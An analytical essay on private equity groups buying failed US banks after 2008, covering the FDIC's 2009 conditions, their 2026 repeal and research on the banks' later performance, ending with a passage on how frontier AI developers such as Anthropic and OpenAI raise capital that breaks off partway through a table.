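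Bank fees, rather than taxes, finance the FDIC's fund, and the agency calculated that selling BankUnited saved the fund $1.5 billion compared with a liquidation. The trade union SEIU (2009) feared that the deal might be "another bonus to corporations at taxpayers' expense", and its case was stronger on the profits than on the cost to taxpayers. The FDIC held a warrant that entitled it to part of any gain, but the minimum it was due when BankUnited listed its shares was $25 million, less than 1% of what the failure had cost. The investors kept at least two-thirds of their original investment after the listing.

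Wilbur Ross, whose firm was one of the buyers, said the BankUnited purchase was the first time a private equity group had taken over a bank immediately after its seizure. American Banker's *Has BankUnited Broken a Logjam for Private Equity* reported disagreement about why this had not happened sooner. Some people in the industry blamed regulators, who they thought were uneasy about private equity. Others said the firms had held back until they felt sure they wouldn't trigger the holding company rules.

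### How many banks the consortia bought

Nineteen consortia used 20 charters to buy failed banks. On average, each had 3.4 investors with stakes of 5% or more. If those investors each stayed below 25% of the votes, together they could hold only about 85%. The rest must have belonged to managers and smaller investors, unless one member accepted control, as Hilltop had been prepared to do.

Each consortium bid on about five banks and bought three. Together they bought 62 of the 456 failed banks sold between 2009 and 2014 (13%), which held $66 billion of the $279 billion in assets (24%). IndyMac and BankUnited accounted for about half of that $66 billion. Both were savings institutions, which the Federal Reserve's 2008 statement did not cover, so its equity limits were not a direct cause of the two largest purchases.

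### What the public gained and gave up

Johnston-Ross and colleagues estimate that private equity buyers saved the FDIC $3.63 billion. If those buyers had not bid, 25 of the 62 failed banks they bought would have been liquidated, and the other 37 would have gone to bidders whose offers cost the FDIC more. The estimate assumes that the other bidders would have made the same bids without private equity. They might have offered less with less competition, which would make the true saving larger. But some banks that lost interest once private equity arrived might have bid, which would make it smaller.

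Approval in advance also removed most of the delay that makes owner vetting a problem in a crisis. Officials could examine investors over weeks or months, and the investors could still bid at short notice. The consortia accepted this examination, and many used the resulting approval to buy several banks, but they arranged their shareholdings to avoid the continuing duties.

As a result, no single investor owed the bank support. If the capital of the $9 billion bank in the example fell too low, regulators could demand a guarantee from the new holding company of up to $450 million, or 5% of the bank's assets. But the holding company has already put its $900 million into the bank and has no other money. The five funds behind it may have billions, but they have no duty to contribute.

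The investors might still choose to put in more money. Suppose another $200 million would raise the value of the bank's existing shares by $300 million. A sole owner would invest it and gain $100 million. If a fund with a 20% stake supplied all of it, its existing shares would rise by only $60 million, leaving it with a $140 million loss. It would therefore want the other four investors to contribute their portions, or want new shares in return. New voting shares could take it past 25% of the votes, and negotiating a rescue together would make all five look more like a group acting in concert. The rules therefore discourage the investors from cooperating when the bank needs more capital.

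The FDIC could make up for some of this by requiring more capital at the start, and in September 2009 it began requiring such buyers to keep common equity of at least 10% of assets. Capital already in the bank is also easier to use than a claim on its owner, as the FDIC found when it recovered almost nothing from IndyMac's original parent company.

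## The FDIC's 2009 conditions for private investors and their repeal in 2026

On 21 May 2009, the day it sold BankUnited to private investors, the FDIC said it would issue guidance for such buyers. Its board released a proposal in July. In *Proposed Statement of Policy on Qualifications for Failed Bank Acquisitions*, FDIC officials Thompson and Bradfield explained to the board that investors could avoid some of the responsibilities of owning a bank by placing a shell holding company between themselves and the bank.

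The board adopted a softer final version by four votes to one on 26 August (Mondaq, 2009) and published it on 2 September. The dissenter, John Bowman, was acting director of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had approved the investors in IndyMac and BankUnited.

The FDIC's *Final Statement of Policy on Qualifications for Failed Bank Acquisitions* (2009) was guidance and bound only investors who agreed to its terms. Anyone who wanted a failed bank's deposits still had little choice but to agree, because the FDIC decided who could bid and whether a new bank got deposit insurance.

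### What commenters changed

The FDIC's *Proposed Statement of Policy on Qualifications for Failed Bank Acquisitions* (2009) would have required Tier 1 capital of 15% of assets for three years. Senior officials at federal financial regulators complained that the proposal would cut off private capital, according to Gibson Dunn (2009). The FDIC received 61 individual letters, mostly from private capital firms and their representatives, and 3,190 form letters supporting the proposal.

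The firms objected that the proposed 15% was three times the ordinary standard for a "well capitalized" bank and about twice the industry average. Most suggested between 5% and 10%, and 8% was the most common figure. One commenter argued for 7.5% because the buyer of a failed bank takes its assets at current market values and the FDIC shares losses on the riskiest ones. Another wanted at least 12%. The FDIC (2009) had invited suggestions for a lower figure when it announced the proposal, so it may never have expected to keep 15%.

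| Subject | July proposal | Final statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital in the first three years | Tier 1 capital of 15% of assets | Tier 1 common equity of 10% of assets, or more if the FDIC saw a need |
| Source of strength | The investors' holding company would sell shares or borrow to support the bank | Dropped |
| Investors who own several banks | Majority owners pledge their shares in each bank | Only owners of 80% or more do so |
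| Loans to investors and their companies | Banned | Banned, except for existing loans |
| Sale of the investors' shares | Needs FDIC approval for three years | Same, with easier transfers to affiliates |
| Small investors | Exempt, but with no percentage given | Exempt at 5% of the votes or less |
| End of the conditions | None | Possible after seven years of good examination ratings |

The reduction in required capital was smaller than it looks, because preferred stock did not count towards the new 10%. A buyer that had planned to meet the 15% with 10% common stock and 5% preferred stock would have needed the same amount of common stock under the final version.

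The source-of-strength clause would have required only that the holding company raise money, but seven commenters feared unlimited liability. Several added that their funds' rules barred them from putting more money into a company they had already bought. Some proposed a less demanding commitment, in which investors would promise not to use their votes to block the bank from raising capital elsewhere. The FDIC dropped the clause without adopting this alternative, though the alternative would have helped if members of a consortium disagreed about a rescue.

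### The conditions and the risks behind them

The FDIC defended the capital condition by pointing out that banks insured for less than seven years were overrepresented among the failures of 2008 and 2009, and that most of those failures came between the fourth and seventh years. This is an argument for extra capital in all new banks, whoever owns them. It also justifies the three-year period poorly, because the requirement ended just before the years when most of those failures occurred. After that, the bank only had to stay "well capitalized".

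If the bank fell below 10%, regulators would treat it as undercapitalized. A bank with 9% could have had to provide the recovery plan and parent guarantee required of weak banks under the 1991 law, even though it had nearly twice the capital of an ordinary bank that just met the "well capitalized" standard.

Investors had to keep their shares for three years unless the FDIC let them sell sooner. The agency was sharing the banks' losses, so it wanted stable management and owners who stayed. Supporters also wanted to stop investors from reselling banks for a quick profit. Opponents proposed 18 months and warned that the rule could block a stock market listing even when the bank would get the proceeds. The final text restricts only investors' sales of "their securities", which does not obviously cover new shares that the bank issues. BankUnited listed its shares 20 months after its purchase,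 but the conditions did not apply to it because the deal was completed before they were adopted.

The bank could not lend to its investors, their funds, or any company in which an investor had held at least 10% of the equity for 30 days. A consortium member that controlled no bank could own truck makers and restaurants, and the FDIC saw a "temptation" to have the bank lend to those businesses. The limits in sections 23A and 23B depend on control, so they might not apply to such an investor. The ban was also stricter than those limits, which allow some lending to affiliates.

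If the same investors held at least 80% of two banks, the cross-support condition required them to pledge their shares in each to the FDIC, to cover its losses if one bank failed. If that failure cost the FDIC $200 million and the investors' shares in the other bank were worth $300 million, the FDIC could take $200 million worth of those shares. Fund managers objected that a manager might have bought the two banks through separate funds with different clients. The 80% threshold largely answered this objection, but it also made the condition easy to avoid, because a group could bring in new partners for 21% of the second bank and owe no pledge.

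Two conditions concerned who the owners were. Investors generally could not use companies in countries whose secrecy laws kept information from US regulators. The FDIC exempted subsidiaries of groups whose home regulator supervised the whole group to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction. Commenters pointed out that this exception suited foreign banks but hardly any investment funds, which often use offshore vehicles for tax reasons. The FDIC replied that funds could organize efficient structures in the United States.

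The FDIC also refused ownership structures that hid who made the decisions, a rule aimed at silo funds. Some sponsors offered full disclosure and said their silos would accept regulation as bank holding companies. The FDIC still refused, because it thought silos existed to artificially separate the sponsor's other businesses from the bank, and it doubted that a silo could support the bank. The Federal Reserve's 2008 statement had left the status of silo funds unsettled, but the FDIC ruled them out for failed banks.

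Investors had to disclose the size of their funds, their returns, their marketing documents, their managers and everyone else in the chain of ownership. They also had to provide monthly lists of affiliates. The FDIC expected about 20 investors to spend roughly 40 hours a year each on both tasks, and it thought the disclosure requirements would deter few of them.

Finally, anyone who owned 10% or more of a failed bank could not bid for it. Owners have less reason to save a bank if they can buy it back without its old losses and with the FDIC sharing the new ones. Private equity firms at an FDIC meeting in July supported this ban, according to Gibson Dunn. Other commenters warned that it might exclude the bid that would cost the FDIC least.

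### Who was exempt

An investor with 5% of the votes or less was exempt if it was not acting in concert with others. A consortium could hardly use this exemption, because it would need at least 20 members, and they would have to bid jointly while persuading the FDIC that they were not acting in concert.

Investors who joined an established bank holding company were also exempt if that company had a "strong majority interest" in the new bank. The FDIC took this to mean an interest of at least two-thirds, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC Opens Door to Private Equity Acquisitions of Failed Banks* (2026). Davis Polk concluded in 2009 that existing banks explicitly remained the FDIC's preferred buyers.

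Mutual funds were exempt only from the three-year holding period, because they must let their investors withdraw money on demand. The board could waive any condition if this was best for the insurance fund and the board could achieve the same aims another way.

### What the capital condition did to bids

A bank with $10 billion of assets that earns $80 million a year returns 8% on $1 billion of equity and 16% on $500 million. Investors who want 15% a year would invest $500 million in this bank but not $1 billion, unless the FDIC sold it to them for less.

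The required discount is less than the extra $500 million, because the investors can take that money out after three years. Assume that until then it saves the bank 3% interest on money it would otherwise have borrowed. At a 15% required return, one extra dollar of capital is worth

0.03/1.15 + 0.03/1.15² + 1.03/1.15³ = $0.73,

so it costs the investors 27 cents, which they will take off their bid. If the $80 million continues indefinitely, it is worth $80 million / 0.15 = $533 million to them. The table gives their highest bid under four capital rules, each lasting three years and followed by the ordinary 5%.

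| Capital required | Investors put in | Worth to them | Highest bid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (ordinary well-capitalized bank) | $500 million | $533 million | They pay the FDIC $33 million |
| 8% (usual for a new bank) | $800 million | $751 million | The FDIC pays them $49 million |
| 10% (final statement) | $1 billion | $896 million | The FDIC pays them $104 million |
| 15% (July proposal) | $1.5 billion | $1,259 million | The FDIC pays them $241 million |

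An established bank that needs only 5% capital could outbid the investors by up to $137 million with the same plans for the same loans. Most of that gap would exist without the 2009 statement, because the FDIC typically asks new banks for 8%, according to Simpson Thacher. The statement's higher requirement accounts for only about $55 million of the gap, or roughly half a percent of the bank's assets, and somewhat more if the investors could have met part of the 8% with preferred stock.

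These figures probably overstate the cost, because a bank with more capital is safer and its investors should accept a lower return. If they accept 9% on the extra money, the difference in cost between 5% and 10% capital falls from $137 million to $76 million.

In exchange, the FDIC gets another $500 million of equity that absorbs losses before it does. If it receives $137 million less for the bank, it breaks even when the chance of losses using up the whole $500 million within three years is 27%. If it receives only $76 million less, the break-even chance is 15%. Few banks are that risky, though a failed bank under new managers might be. The condition could cost the FDIC less than these amounts if a rival's bid was nearly as high, or more if nobody else bid.

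The condition would have required more capital from BankUnited's investors. They put in $900 million against $12.7 billion of purchased assets, or about 7%. The final statement would have required roughly $1.27 billion, and the July proposal about $1.9 billion.

### Nonbank bids in 2023

According to Semafor, the private equity firms Blackstone, Apollo and Sixth Street and the corporate credit card provider Brex bid for parts of Silicon Valley Bank when it failed in March 2023. Another bank, First Citizens, won. It took all the deposits and bought $72 billion of loans at a 23% discount. BNN Bloomberg (2023) put the cost to the FDIC at $20 billion. In the auction of First Republic weeks later, Apollo and the asset manager BlackRock supported proposals by PNC, but JPMorgan Chase won.

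Jonathan McKernan, a member of the FDIC's board, complained that nonbanks had not been able to bid on the same terms as banks. American Banker's *FDIC's McKernan says failed-bank auctions aren't competitive* shows that the terms he meant were loss sharing and financing from the FDIC. Neither was related to the 2009 conditions, which also did not cover a company that bid for loans but not deposits.

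A nonbank that wanted to buy a whole bank first needed a charter. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, investors had used the OCC's shelf charters for failed banks only twice, both times in 2010, and the OCC did not grant another until December 2023. Most of the consortia that bought failed banks after the crisis must have used other charters, as the buyers of IndyMac and BankUnited did. An investor without a charter could not have bought Silicon Valley Bank's deposits in March 2023 even without the 2009 conditions.

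### The repeal

FDIC chairman Travis Hill announced the planned repeal on 11 March 2026. *An Update on Reforms to the Regulatory Toolkit* (Hill, 2026) describes a large bank that fails with almost no warning and attracts only a few expensive bids from other banks, while nonbanks with money have "no path" to buy it quickly. The board unanimously approved the repeal on 19 March, and it took effect on 23 March.

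The FDIC gave three main reasons for the repeal: the conditions were stricter than the law required, they added another approval for investors to obtain, and banks now fail so fast that losing a bidder could be very costly. American Banker's *FDIC opens failed bank auctions to private equity firms* quotes Hill's broader argument from the previous October that the risk of finding no buyer, or only an expensive one, might outweigh the risk that some buyers would later get into trouble.

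The FDIC wrote that the 2009 conditions "may" have limited nonbanks' options in 2023 and "may" deter investment, but it did not estimate how many bidders it had lost or what their absence had cost. *Rescission of Statement of Policy on Qualifications for Failed Bank Acquisitions* (Billingsley, 2026) made the staff's case to the board in three paragraphs and also gave no figures. Simpson Thacher nevertheless told clients that the FDIC had recognized a significant deterrent effect, and American Banker wrote that the 2009 policy had "barred" nonbanks from buying failed banks.

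The 2009 conditions clearly had not barred private investors from buying failed banks. Consortia bought 62 between 2009 and 2014, and apart from IndyMac and BankUnited, most of those purchases probably came after the FDIC adopted the conditions in August 2009. Investors were willing to accept the conditions when the FDIC offered generous loss sharing. These purchases do not show how many other investors gave up, but the FDIC could have tried to find out. It knows who inspected each failed bank and who then bid, so it could have compared the share of investors who bid after an inspection before and after August 2009.

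The FDIC asked for public comments in 2009 but not for the repeal, because the law does not require them for general statements of policy. A White House office decided that the repeal was not a "significant regulatory action", so the FDIC did not have to assess the repeal's costs and benefits.

### The case for keeping the conditions

Hill argued that the repeal would not increase risk because the ordinary rules would remain. But the FDIC found in 2009 that investors in some consortia were not subject to the Bank Holding Company Act, the Change in Bank Control Act, the limits on affiliate lending, or the liability between sister banks. For those investors, the 2009 conditions substituted for the ordinary rules.

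The lending ban is the best example. If five funds each hold 20% of a bank and none controls it, section 23A may not limit the bank's loans to the funds' companies. The FDIC kept the ban in 2009 after considering two arguments against it: commenters thought separate rules on lending to a bank's insiders were enough, and examiners can still object to unsafe loans. When the FDIC repealed the ban in 2026, it did not explain why the gap in section 23A had stopped mattering.

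It also gave no separate reason for lifting the ban on bids for a failed bank by its large shareholders, though even the private equity firms had supported that ban.

Simpson Thacher replies that the FDIC never showed that banks owned by private equity were riskier than others. The firm is right that the 2009 evidence concerned young banks in general. It also cites Johnston-Ross and her colleagues, who found that private equity helped stabilize the system by buying failed banks. But many of the buyers they studied had accepted the 2009 conditions, so the findings are weak evidence about how such buyers would behave without those conditions.

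American Banker also mentions the concern that selling failed banks to large institutions concentrates the industry. That counts in favour of the repeal, since a private group that outbid JPMorgan Chase for First Republic would have kept the country's largest bank from growing further.

The FDIC would probably have attracted nearly as many bidders if it had repealed only the 10% capital condition and the three-year holding period, which imposed most of the measurable cost on investors. It could have kept the ban on affiliate lending, the disclosure requirements and the ban on bids by existing owners. These placed little burden on honest investors and dealt with risks that the ordinary rules do not fully cover.

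### Prequalification and emergency charters

In January 2026 the FDIC began a pilot programme to approve nonbank bidders before a bank fails. LaForce, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Nonbanks and Failed Bank Acquisitions*, expected the full process to follow after the pilot. The programme covers bids for loans and other assets, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. The FDIC has also created a scheme to lend nonbank buyers part of the price. That scheme addresses McKernan's complaint more directly than the repeal does.

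Whole banks remain much harder to buy because of the approvals a new bank needs. Hill said the most recent applicant for a shelf charter had waited about 22 months from its first application until the FDIC let it bid, which is longer than such charters usually last. Some people expected a rush of applications after the OCC approved a shelf charter for Porticoes National Bank in 2023, but LaForce and colleagues report that none followed.

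Hill wants an emergency exception that would let a nonbank set up a shelf charter quickly after a bank fails suddenly. The FDIC was working on a way to decide on deposit insurance as soon as an application arrived, but the other agencies would have to speed up their approvals too. If officials have only a weekend to vet investors, they will have to rely on information they already hold, so prequalification would need to cover buyers of whole banks as well as buyers of loans.

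The agencies do not appear to have published a proposal for emergency charters by early October 2026. In June, however, the FDIC proposed to cut more than half of the required content of large banks' plans for their own failure, and to exempt banks with less than $100 billion of assets from filing them. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026) reports that the exemption would cover 16 of the 48 banks that now file plans. Hill wants the plans to focus on information that helps the FDIC sell a bank, but it would have no plans for those 16.

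In September the board proposed faster reviews of bank mergers, with decisions on many standard applications within 90 days, according to Mondaq's *FDIC Board Proposes Two New Rules And Rescinds A 2016 Supervisory Statement* (2026). That would help established banks rather than investors who still need a charter.

The repeal did not change the Bank Holding Company Act, which investors still have to deal with even if they have a charter. LaForce and colleagues call the Act an onerous hurdle.

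## How failed banks bought by private equity performed

The best evidence on how private equity owners ran the failed banks they bought comes from a study by Johnston-Ross and colleagues, circulated as a working paper in 2021 and published in the Journal of Finance in 2025. They conclude that private equity groups bought weak banks, saved the FDIC money, and afterwards kept more branches open and attracted more deposits than ordinary banks that bought similar failed banks. The main estimates for branches and deposits are the same in the working paper and the published version's online appendix.

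The study covers the 455 failed banks that found buyers between 2009 and 2014, including the 62 that private equity groups bought. (Two buyers split one of the others, so the authors count 456 purchases.) They classify a buyer as private equity if nonbank investors used a new or "inflatable" charter to bid. Private equity firms owned roughly 70% of the average buying group, and family offices, asset managers and other institutions owned much of the rest.

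### Weak banks in weak markets

| Average before failure | Bought by private equity | Bought by other banks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total assets | $1.35 billion | $628 million |
| Tier 1 capital ratio | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Net interest margin | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Construction loans, share of all loans | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| Repossessed property, share of assets | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Seriously overdue loans at neighbouring banks | 4.8% | 3.4% |
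| Failed banks in the same state | 53 | 35 |

A bank's net interest margin is the interest it earns minus the interest it pays, as a share of its interest-earning assets. Construction loans were especially risky in this crisis because a half-finished building is poor collateral.

The usual buyer of a failed bank is a healthy bank nearby, which knows the local borrowers and can merge branches. When nearby banks had bad loans of their own, private equity was more likely to buy. Private equity groups also chose these banks deliberately, rather than bidding on everything and winning only what other buyers refused. Johnston-Ross and colleagues looked at every bid, including losing ones, and found that private equity bid more often on failed banks with little capital and troubled neighbours.

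About two banks bid in the auctions that the average private equity group entered, compared with about four in the auctions that the average bank entered. The authors see private equity as filling a gap that weak local banks had left, but investors looking for a bargain would also go where they expected few rivals. Both explanations can be true, and the FDIC gains from an extra bidder either way.

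### The $3.63 billion saving

To estimate the saving, the authors used the FDIC's figures for what each bid would cost its insurance fund. For the 62 banks that private equity bought, they removed all private equity bids, left the other bids unchanged, and asked what the FDIC would have done.

- For 37 banks, at least one ordinary bank had made an offer that beat liquidation. The best of these offers would have cost the FDIC $2.34 billion more in total, or about $63 million per bank. In eight cases the runner-up was another private equity group, so the authors skipped it and used the best bid from a bank.
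- For the other 25, no ordinary bank had beaten liquidation. Liquidating them would have cost $1.29 billion more, or about $52 million each.

The sum is $3.63 billion, about 5% of the $73 billion that bank failures cost the fund in the crisis.

FDIC staff reached a similar figure in a separate study, *Private-Equity-Backed Acquisitions of Failed Banks, 2008–2013* (French, Hamm and colleagues, 2021), using a slightly narrower definition that covers 60 banks. They put the cost of those failures at $21.3 billion and found that without private equity it would have been $24.6 billion, with 24 of the banks liquidated. Johnston-Ross helped supply the staff's data and both estimates rely on the FDIC's own cost figures, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if the studies were fully independent.

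The FDIC forecast those figures before each sale. If private equity owners had later managed the loans badly and claimed more under loss sharing, the real saving would have been smaller. The paper tests this with 304 purchases that had loss sharing. After adjusting for the health of the failed bank, total losses on the covered loans were 1.3 percentage points lower under private equity. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the estimate is so imprecise that losses could also have been 5 points higher. On BankUnited's $10.7 billion of covered assets, a 5-point difference would be more than $500 million.

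### Comparing auctions that either side could have won

A simple comparison of the two groups of banks after their sale would be misleading. Private equity bought weaker banks, which might have done worse under any owner or might have had more room to recover. Ideally, a researcher would assign failed banks to buyers by lottery. The authors looked for auctions that came close to one:

1. They kept auctions in which both private equity groups and ordinary banks had bid.
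2. Of these, they kept those in which one kind of buyer won and the other kind came second.
3. They then dropped every auction in which the two bids differed by 5% or more of the failed bank's assets. For a bank with $200 million of assets, roughly the median, the gap had to be below $10 million.
4. This left 48 sales. Private equity won 25 and banks won 23.
5. Finally, they compared branches in the same state whose banks had failed in the same year, adjusting for each bank's size, capital, deposits and loans.

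Because the bids were sealed, small differences in bidders' guesses could decide the winner when two offers were nearly equal. The failed banks that private equity bidders narrowly won should therefore have been similar, on average, to those they narrowly lost, and later differences in performance should reflect who bought them.

The authors tested this by comparing the two groups before failure and found no statistically significant differences. With only 48 banks, however, such a test can miss large differences. Repossessed property made up 7.7% of assets at the banks private equity won and 5.1% at the others. The 2021 table also shows a negative average for repossessed property at one group of neighbouring banks, which is impossible and presumably an error.

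A 5% gap also isn't very narrow. It is half of the 10% capital that the FDIC required from private buyers, so a winner could have valued the bank quite differently from the runner-up. The researchers couldn't use a tighter limit because the FDIC kept the exact gaps confidential and told them only whether each one was under 5%, 5% to 10%, or over 10%.

### Branches, deposits and local economies

The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between outcomes under private equity and those under ordinary banks over the three years after the sale.

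| Outcome | Close auctions | All purchases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a branch closed | 14.8 lower | 7.2 lower |
| Chance that it closed and the bank left the county | 7.0 lower | 2.7 lower |
| Deposit growth | 35.6 higher | 21.4 higher |
| Growth in number of small business loans in the county | 32.0 higher | 12.5 higher |
| Growth in value of those loans | 15.4 higher | 7.7 higher |
| Change in interest rate on those loans | 0.32 lower | 0.07 lower |
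| Employment growth in the county | 6.5 higher | 3.9 higher |
| Growth in total personal income | 1.5 higher | 1.1 higher |
| Growth in income per person | 0.7 higher | 0.2 higher (could be chance) |

About 20% of the branches in the close auctions closed within three years, so a difference of 14.8 points is very large. Customers lose little when a buyer closes one of two branches that are close together, so the authors also counted closures that left the county with no branch of either the failed bank or its buyer. Johnston-Ross and colleagues later excluded closures with another branch nearby and still found a gap of 13.7 points.

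Deposit growth at failed banks looked similar under private equity and ordinary bank owners after one year, but very different after three. If a failed bank's deposits in a county fell by 20% under an ordinary bank, the estimate implies they would have grown by about 16% under private equity. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 57 percentage points.

Part of this growth came from paying savers more. Banks that private equity bought offered deposit rates about 0.1 percentage points higher, when the average rate was 1.16%. The authors attribute about 45% of the gain in deposits to these rates and 10% to keeping branches open. They credit the remaining 45%, which neither factor explains, to the banks becoming better at attracting deposits. They took the formula for this split from another study because their sample was too small to estimate one.

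A bank may pay high rates because it is struggling to keep its customers. The authors argue that these banks weren't struggling, since they gained market share, but any bank can gain share by paying more. The fall in their costs is better evidence that they recovered. Their noninterest expenses, as a share of income, fell by 8.5 percentage points more than those of failed banks under ordinary owners.

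Lending at the banks owned by private equity also became less risky. In three years, construction loans fell from 19% to 9% of their loans, while business loans rose from 11% to 21%.

### How much of the local recovery to believe

The results for branches and deposits are more convincing than those for whole counties. A typical county in the close-auction sample had about 5,400 jobs, so 6.5 percentage points of extra growth means about 350 more jobs. The failed banks' branches averaged between $50 million and $60 million in deposits, and changing the owner of one or two such branches seems unlikely to create that many jobs. The 276 counties in the sample come from at most 48 auctions, so a few regional recoveries could account for much of the difference.

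The small business results have problems too. They cover only loans backed by the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, and they count every lender in the county, so the failed bank's new owner may not have made the extra loans. The estimates are also hard to reconcile. If the number of loans grew by 32% more than in other counties and their total value by 15% more, the average loan should have shrunk by about an eighth relative to those counties. The paper instead reports an increase, though not a statistically significant one.

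The later appendix partly shows who made the loans, using reports that banks file under the law on lending to local communities. Its measure of loans per branch rose by 1.31 over three years at banks owned by private equity, compared with 0.59 at other buyers of failed banks and 0.39 at other local lenders.

As the table shows, the effects are smaller across all purchases than in the close auctions. The paper attributes this to private equity generally buying weaker banks, which hides some of its contribution in the larger sample. That is plausible, but small samples also tend to produce exaggerated estimates. Including auctions with gaps of up to 10% between bids lowered the branch effect from 14.8 to 11.5 points and the deposit effect from 35.6 to 26.8, as expected under either explanation. I would rely on the direction of the results and treat the close-auction figures as the high end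 of the range.

Loss sharing need not distort the comparison much. It covered 38 of the 48 close auctions, but the FDIC counts its expected cost when ranking bids. Two close bids therefore had about the same expected cost to the FDIC, including the guarantee, so private equity could not have won a much larger subsidy than the bank it narrowly beat. However, the study cannot show how private equity would have managed these banks without a guarantee.

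Johnston Ross's and Puri's ties to the FDIC also deserve some weight. Johnston Ross has worked there since 2013, according to her curriculum vitae, and the 2021 appendix lists an FDIC affiliation for Puri. The agency had allowed these sales, and it supplied confidential data that outsiders cannot easily check. Peer review reduces the worry about the methods, but it does not give outsiders access to the bid data.

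The study also covers only a small part of private equity's investment in banks. French and colleagues estimate that investors put about $5.4 billion of new capital into the buyers of failed banks. They cite American Banker's count of 187 private equity deals, worth $31 billion, in US banks between 2008 and late 2012. Most of the $31 billion must have gone into banks that were still open, where investors had no FDIC guarantee and often no control.

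### What became of the buyers

Of the 19 groups, 15 had sold or merged their banks by early 2020, two had listed them on the stock market, one still owned its bank, and one had liquidated. Few, if any, had stripped their banks and left them to fail, as critics often expect private equity to do. The groups that sold or listed had held their banks for 6.5 years on average. Nine of the 15 banks went to local banks, which were the natural buyers but had been too weak to bid during the crisis.

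The liquidated bank appears to be CertusBank, which had bought five failed banks. Johnston-Ross and colleagues report that its deposit insurance ended because of unsound practices, while French and colleagues say that it gave up its insurance voluntarily in 2015 and wound itself up without FDIC help. No private equity buyer on the staff's list had failed by the end of 2020. Of 225 ordinary banks that bought failed ones, two closed. One in 19 is a higher rate, but one case is not enough to establish a pattern. These years also fell within a long economic recovery, so the record is weak evidence of how the banks would have coped with another crisis.

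On average, the investors got back 2.1 times their money, a return of about 12% a year, when private equity funds of similar age earned less than 8%. If that average applied to the whole $5.4 billion, they made about $2.5 billion more than they would have at 8% a year for 6.5 years. Some of this was fair pay for a risk that few others would take in 2009, but the extra return still suggests that more competition could have saved the FDIC more than $3.63 billion.

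### OneWest's foreclosures

The study did not measure how banks treated borrowers who fell behind on their mortgages, which is what OneWest, the buyer of IndyMac, was most criticized for. In April 2011 the Office of Thrift Supervision ordered OneWest to correct failings in how it handled foreclosures. In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a 2013 memo in which lawyers in the California attorney general's office alleged widespread violations of the state's foreclosure laws and recommended a lawsuit. The state did not sue, so no court ruled on the allegations.

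This record weakens any claim that private equity was good for everyone the banks dealt with, but it does not show that private equity caused the harm. Federal regulators issued similar orders at the same time to 13 other mortgage companies, most of them owned by ordinary banking groups. IndyMac had failed because of its risky mortgages, so many of its borrowers would probably have faced foreclosure under any owner. A fair test would compare how often similar loans under different owners ended in foreclosure or had their repayment terms eased. The study did not attempt this comparison.

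### Vetted buyers with extra capital

The study's most important limit is that it contains no unvetted buyers, since every private equity buyer in it had passed an official review. Of the 60 purchases on the staff's list, 52 also came after the FDIC's 2009 conditions took effect.

The extra capital alone could explain some of the results. A bank with 10% capital can keep branches open and make new loans when a rival with 5% may have to shrink. The rules on capital, resale and lending to affiliates lasted three years, and the study measured branches, deposits and lending over the same three years, so its results mostly cover the time when those rules still applied.

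Vetting also influenced who ran the banks. Johnston-Ross and colleagues suggest that private equity succeeded partly because it hired good managers. All 19 chief executives came from banking, with an average of 29 years' experience, and none came from the private equity firms. But French and colleagues report that proposals failed when managers had no experience with problem loans, the business plan was vague or too aggressive, or investors wanted to pay in their capital gradually as the bank grew. A group that wanted to put its own inexperienced staff in charge would probably never have entered the sample.

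After the sale, the FDIC required OneWest to give notice before any major change to its business plan and to report every quarter on how far it had departed from that plan. Its two largest investors, Paulson and J.C. Flowers, each held 24.99% and had to accept limits on their influence over the bank and their dealings with it.

The study is therefore good evidence for letting vetted private equity firms buy failed banks, but it only weakly supports the FDIC's 2026 decision to drop its conditions on these purchases. Future buyers will still need charters and approvals, but without those conditions they may hold less capital and sell sooner than the owners in the study.

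Removing vetting altogether would be a much larger step, and a rough calculation shows the risk. By the staff's figures, private equity saved the FDIC an average of $55 million per bank, but each failure still cost it an average of $355 million. If unvetted buyers saved the same $55 million on each additional bank they bought, and each bank that failed again cost another $355 million, the FDIC would lose money if more than about 15% of those banks failed again. The 15% is approximate because IndyMac and BankUnited inflate both averages, and because a second failure might cost less after the first sale had already written down the bad loans.

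Nobody knows what share of unvetted buyers would fail, but there is some evidence from before 1978, when the Change in Bank Control Act began requiring people to give notice before buying a bank. French and colleagues cite a congressional report on the 101 banks that failed between 1960 and 1977. Fraud and insider abuse caused the vast majority of those failures, and Congress was concerned that some people were buying banks to use the money for themselves. Long-standing owners can commit fraud too, so it is unclear how many of the failures vetting would have prevented.

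## How frontier AI developers raise capital and who holds their shares

The largest AI developers need capital mostly to pay for computing capacity, which they order before they have the revenue to cover it, whereas banks that looked for new shareholders in 2008 needed money to cover losses they had already taken.

### What the money pays for

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases at the end of September 2026, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. About $70.7 billion is due within 12 months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, which would not quite cover those 12 months of payments even if the company had no other costs. Revenue is growing quickly, but Anthropic has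 to sign its contracts before that revenue arrives. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom.

OpenAI has said it will spend more than $1.4 trillion on physical infrastructure in the coming years, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) explains that OpenAI buys more of its own chips and servers while Anthropic mostly rents them, so OpenAI needs more of the money up front.

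Anthropic raised $30 billion from shareholders in February 2026, $65 billion in May and $117.6 billion in November. The total, $212.6 billion, is more than the Treasury put into banks through the Capital Purchase Program, before adjusting for inflation.

### How much of Anthropic each round sold

The table uses the amounts and valuations from Singh's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*, plus the November listing. The last column assumes that each valuation includes the money raised.

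| Date | Raised | Valuation | Share sold to all the round's investors together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $124 million | $461 million | 27% |
| 2022 | $580 million | $3 billion | 19% |
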